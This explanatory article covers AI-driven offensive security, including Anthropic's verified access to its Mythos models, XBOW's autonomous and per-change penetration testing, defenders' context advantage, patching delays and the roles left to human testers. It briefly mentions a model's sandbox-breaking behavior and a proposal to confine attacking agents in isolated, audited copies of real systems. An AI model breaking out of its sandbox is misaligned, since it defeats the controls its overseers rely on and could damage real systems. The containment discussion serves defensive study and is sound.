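Formally, developers may still release any model they like. An executive order of June 2 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and, as Just Security noted, created no mandatory license. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models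 it covers as an open question. Outside checks have also become scarcer. Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, Kelly (2026) wrote in September in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic's rules have since moved toward what Waisman asked for. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of verified access, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Of its newest pair of models, from November, Anthropic offers Fable to all users and invites organizations to apply for Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's filters block penetration testing and exploit writing and pass such requests to an older model, Pogorelec (2026)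 reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

Applicants now mostly gain permission to use hacking abilities that Anthropic's publicly sold model already has. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while the public model, Opus 5.5, rediscovered 81.3% when Anthropic turned off its safeguards.

Some smaller users can get access in other ways. Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code without joining the verification program, and open-source projects can get free scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Individual researchers can apply for the program's lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. But penetration testing requires a higher level that Anthropic grants only to organizations, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum,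 *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). A freelance hacker, as Waisman once was, would not qualify for that level alone.

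## What does he say defenders must change in testing, patching and staffing?

Waisman gave most of his advice on testing, patching and staffing in his March 2026 interview with theCUBE. He told chief information security officers to keep an inventory of their systems, make secure settings the default, set limits within which staff can experiment, and test as fast as engineers write code.

### Attacking one's own systems

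Waisman thinks companies have too many warnings. Their tools already flag possible flaws in their own code and their suppliers' software, but it is hard to tell which warnings matter. A working exploit shows that a flaw matters, because the customer can repeat the same two or three steps and see the break-in. SC Media's *Cut to the chase* similarly warns that teams that rush to patch every reported flaw will spend a huge amount of time on flaws that other defenses already cover.

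XBOW's proof is good but imperfect. *XBOW Features in 2026* (Sood, 2026) gives accuracy figures from the company's documentation. In XBOW's internal tests, more than 90% of findings from established attack methods were real, compared with more than 70% from methods still in public preview, so almost three in ten preview findings could be false. Sood works for a competitor, CodeAnt AI, but the figures are XBOW's own.

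The lack of an exploit proves much less, since a better model or a more patient attacker may succeed where an agent failed. In September 2026, XBOW described a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that human reviewers had passed over. It looked too weak to matter, but XBOW used it to gain full control of a machine. A company that ignored every warning without a working exploit could have ignored that one. A working exploit is a good reason to fix a flaw first, but the other flaws still need attention.

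Waisman also recommends continuous testing, which means testing software whenever it changes. He argues that a test that takes a human three weeks can't keep up now that AI coding tools produce more and larger applications, and even sales and marketing staff write code with them. He expects compliance standards, including the payment card industry's, to move toward continuous testing too.

### Did XBOW deliver a test for every change?

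When theCUBE's hosts asked whether XBOW tested continuously, Waisman answered, "Right now, it's not." His answer was more candid than Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, which calls the product "always-on." Waisman said XBOW had just released a form of incremental testing and would start working on customers' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the main program, between the second and third quarters of 2026. XBOW would compare the new version with the old one and attack only the difference.

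Some of the parts already existed. In February, XBOW (2026) had announced an interface that lets customers' own software start, pause and monitor tests. XBOW's *Offensive Security Needs to Become Continuous* describes a demonstration at RSAC, the security conference where Waisman gave the interview. In it, a developer opened a pull request for an online shop. A script on the code-hosting site GitHub identified the changed parts of the shop and the web addresses they affected, then started an XBOW attack on those addresses. XBOW found that one user could access another user's data by changing an identifier in a request, and the script posted the finding in the pull request.

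The post acknowledges that XBOW needs a running copy of the software to attack, and most teams don't set one up for each pull request. The test also has to finish in minutes to avoid holding up developers.

In November 2026, Sood still found no built-in connection to customers' code repositories. XBOW labeled the documentation for its interface a preview, and only Enterprise customers could use the interface. The test for the kind of flaw in the demonstration was also in preview. This doesn't rule out the setup from RSAC, where the script ran on GitHub and called XBOW. XBOW did not announce a general release of per-change testing on its blog between mid-September and mid-November, though one could have come earlier in the summer. On this evidence, XBOW delivered the components Waisman promised, but customers still had to connect them.

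Price is one reason to test only what changed. Sood lists a temporary offer from Cobalt, a rival, of $3,500 per autonomous test. At that price, a team that merges 20 changes a week would pay about $3.6 million a year to test the whole application for every change.

But a narrow test can miss flaws that arise when new code passes data to old code. Unchanged software also becomes easier to attack whenever a better model comes out. Companies would still need full tests from time to time. XBOW's post also recommends testing after other events, such as newly exposed systems or changes to user accounts.

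### Do defenders win because they know their own systems?

Attackers can run the same tests, so defenders need another advantage to come out ahead. The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks they have one, and Schneier (2025) quotes his argument and agrees with it in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*. Miessler's rule is that "context wins," meaning that whoever sees the most of a target and best keeps it in mind will find or fix its flaws fastest. Insiders know what each application does and which ones matter, while outsiders have to piece that together from public information and scans.

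In October 2025 Miessler thought AI models were far from able to handle a whole company's context. He therefore expected attackers to keep the advantage for three to five years, until late 2028 at the earliest, and for much longer against weaker defenders. That is at least a year later than the end of de Moor's chaos phase. Models have improved a great deal since, which could bring the date forward, but companies still have to collect that context, and many don't have an accurate list of their own systems.

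In the podcast that XBOW summarizes, Waisman similarly said that security teams need an accurate model of their infrastructure, their sensitive data and how far the damage from a break-in could spread. AI agents can use that information to choose targets and to judge whether a flaw is dangerous. But he doesn't assume defenders have this knowledge. He reminded theCUBE of an old saying that whoever knows the network owns it, and said this could be the attacker.

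One commenter on Schneier's blog objected that there are far more ways to break software than to build it correctly, and that no amount of context can change this. The objection is fair when it comes to finding flaws, but context probably helps defenders more in deciding what to fix first and how to fix it without breaking something else.

Defenders can also lose this advantage. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect that once agents get into a company, they will read its documents, identify what is valuable, and adapt the attack to that victim. By then the attacker has much of the same context as the defenders.

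### The academic case for offensive AI

Zhuo and colleagues, who aren't selling a product, reach the same main conclusion as Waisman. Like de Moor, they argue that AI ends the shortage of skill that used to limit attackers. They add that agents can try thousands of targets so cheaply that attacks are profitable even at a low success rate. Because developers' safeguards can't control downloadable models, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to have their own attacking agents to learn which flaws criminals are likely to exploit.

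They propose three steps. Researchers should first build tests that cover a whole attack, because existing tests leave out stages such as combining several exploits. Next, they should train agents by having them practice in simulated networks, where an exploit either works or fails, so that the agents no longer depend on workflows designed by experts. Finally, organizations should keep the strongest agents inside isolated, audited copies of real systems and use what those agents find to train defensive agents, which would be safe to release.

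The third step is very different from XBOW's approach of attacking customers' live or staging sites, and Waisman wants tools like XBOW to be widely available. A sealed copy is safer, since an agent that misbehaves there can't damage a customer's database. But the copy may differ from the real system in a detail that matters, and Waisman took XBOW to HackerOne because success on artificial targets had left room for doubt.

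Zhuo and colleagues also consider whether criminals will avoid AI agents because they are unreliable. They reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and still made money. The campaigns Anthropic has reported since late 2025 support this reply. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping expert-level hacking agents in responsible hands would be a significant challenge. Their paper is an argument and includes no experiment showing that organizations that use attacking agents suffer fewer break-ins.

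### Finding flaws faster is not enough

Testing improves security only when someone acts on the results. Waisman discussed this on an XBOW panel with Dave Aitel of OpenAI and Jason Haddix of the security company Arcanum. The panel said that many security programs are good at finding flaws, but fewer are good at remediation, which covers everything from learning of a flaw to having it fixed and retested. It recommended giving every critical issue an owner and a deadline, and using AI to speed up repairs. XBOW's *The Next Six Months of Offensive Security* places the discussion at RSAC. The company's June 2026 summary, *How CISOs can close the AI security gap before it widens* (Ciccone, 2026), doesn't say which panelist made which point.

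A hypothetical example, not from Waisman, shows why testing frequency and patching speed both matter. Suppose a flaw appears on a random day, any test would find it, and attackers discover it after 30 days. With one test a year, the company learns of the flaw about 182 days after it appears, on average, and then still needs time to fix it.

| Testing | Time to fix | Average time open | Fixed before attackers find it? |
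|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 60 days | About 242 days | Never |
| Within a day of each change | 60 days | About 61 days | Never |
| Once a year | 7 days | About 189 days | Only if the flaw appears in the last 23 days before the test |
| Within a day of each change | 7 days | About 8 days | Always |

Testing after every change shortens the average by about 181 days, and faster repair shortens it by 53. By this measure, Waisman is right to criticize the annual test first. But a company that buys continuous testing and still takes 60 days to fix flaws never fixes them in time, and only a company that both tests and repairs quickly is always safe.

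The example makes testing look more reliable than it is, because real tests miss flaws. If a test limited to the latest change misses one, that code may go unchecked until it changes again or the company runs a full test.

XBOW's product mostly shortens the beginning and end of this process. According to Sood, it suggests a fix for each finding and retests repairs for free, but it doesn't change the customer's code. XBOW has said it is only starting to explore automated repair.

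Large searches for flaws suggest that repair is often the slow part. When Waisman posted in June 2025, owners had fixed less than a third of the flaws they had accepted from XBOW on HackerOne, although some of those reports were recent. Fixing flaws was also harder than finding them for Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Neither case shows how many days a repair typically takes.

AI can help write the patches. Zhuo and colleagues list a best score of 22.3% on a benchmark for repairing security flaws, compared with 78.8% on one for ordinary software problems. Current models are far better than the ones that earned those scores, so writing a patch is becoming less of an obstacle, though companies still have to install it.

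### The limits of faster patching

Brian Blakley, who runs security at Bellini Capital and at ConnectSecure, a vulnerability management company, described that problem in *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (Zorz, 2026). Two years earlier he had expected AI to help attackers and defenders about equally, but he changed his mind because finding flaws got faster for everyone while fixing them didn't. To fix a flaw, a defender has to assess the effect on the business, check that the patch works and is compatible with other software, get approval, and agree on when to interrupt the service.

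Companies sometimes delay patches deliberately. Blakley used to run security for a company that processed $50 billion a year in online payments. It did not shut down its platform every time his team found an urgent flaw, but weighed the risk of an attack against the certain loss of revenue. He says faster patching is necessary but not enough, and advises companies to reduce their exposure while they wait, for instance by isolating the vulnerable system from the rest of the network.

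In the worked example, if the company learns of the flaw on the first day and blocks outside access to the affected page on the third, attackers who find the flaw on day 30 can't reach it, even if the permanent fix takes 60 days. Blakley speaks from experience and gives no measurements, so neither 60 nor seven days should be taken as typical. But his advice doesn't depend on the exact number, and it also works for systems too old to patch.

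Patching speed matters even more for widely used software. Bugcrowd, which sells access to human bug hunters, says the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 53 days in 2024 to eight hours in 2026. Rapid7 found a much smaller fall using a different measure, and Bugcrowd benefits when companies are alarmed. But if Bugcrowd's figure is even roughly right, seven days is too long to take to repair a publicly known flaw. Flaws in a company's own web application usually aren't published, so attackers have to find them first.

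### What is left for people to do?

Waisman told theCUBE that humans should set the strategy for a test and direct it toward what matters most to the company. He also thought hackers had a creativity that language models could not fully replace. The models would find the routine, easy-to-find flaws, which he called "low hanging fruits."

In the same interview he said that the models behave like human penetration testers "at the same skill level." Customers often run XBOW and a human tester on the same application and compare the results, but he didn't say which usually does better. His company's public statements are also mixed. Federico Kirschbaum, who heads its Security Lab, argued in Security Conversations' *Federico Kirschbaum on XBOW, AI Hackers, and the Future of Pen Testing* (2026) that penetration testing isn't dying and is finally becoming accessible to more than the largest companies.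 Four months later, XBOW published a post about why AI testing "is replacing" crowdsourced bug hunting.

In practice, people still do more than set strategy. XBOW's account of the Linux flaw says its autonomous research still needed a human decision, and according to Sood, XBOW's page on Amazon's marketplace promises a final review by a human expert. *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cobalt's autonomous service keeps experienced testers in every engagement to review the plan and enforce its limits. These jobs involve judgment and accountability more than creative attacks.

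The experts who spoke to CyberScoop in 2025 didn't expect AI to replace bug hunters soon either, but some of the evidence is now out of date. The article cited a study by the AI security company Dreadnode in which Claude solved 43 of 70 hacking challenges, and every model failed the two that take humans longest. Models have improved far too much since then for those results to show where human skill is still needed.

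Casey Ellis's forecast has held up better. He expected AI to compete with people mainly in the initial search for flaws, which he said "isn't the hard part" of bounty work. He advised bug hunters to learn what the systems do badly and work on that. Will Pearce, Dreadnode's founder, expected people to keep directing the work at a more abstract level, which is close to what Waisman says now.

According to the June panel summary, security expertise with a working knowledge of AI engineering is one of the most valuable combinations of skills for the coming months. People with both understand how an attack proceeds and can use that knowledge to build tools, instruct agents, test the agents' work and limit what they may do. The panel warned that without that structure, a model can confidently follow a wrong path and run up a large bill.

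Frederic Bull, the security officer of the software company Gremlin, says in *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* (Zorz, 2026) that his team handled about nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same number of staff. That suggests AI can absorb much of the extra work, at least at one company, though handling a vulnerability doesn't always mean fixing it. Bull doesn't think more staff is the answer, and his company now favors applicants with enough experience to notice when an AI is confidently wrong.

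If other companies hire the same way, beginners will have a harder time. Routine flaws are good practice for new testers, and Waisman entered the field without formal training. He told theCUBE what experienced people should do once AI handles those flaws, but not how newcomers would get experience.
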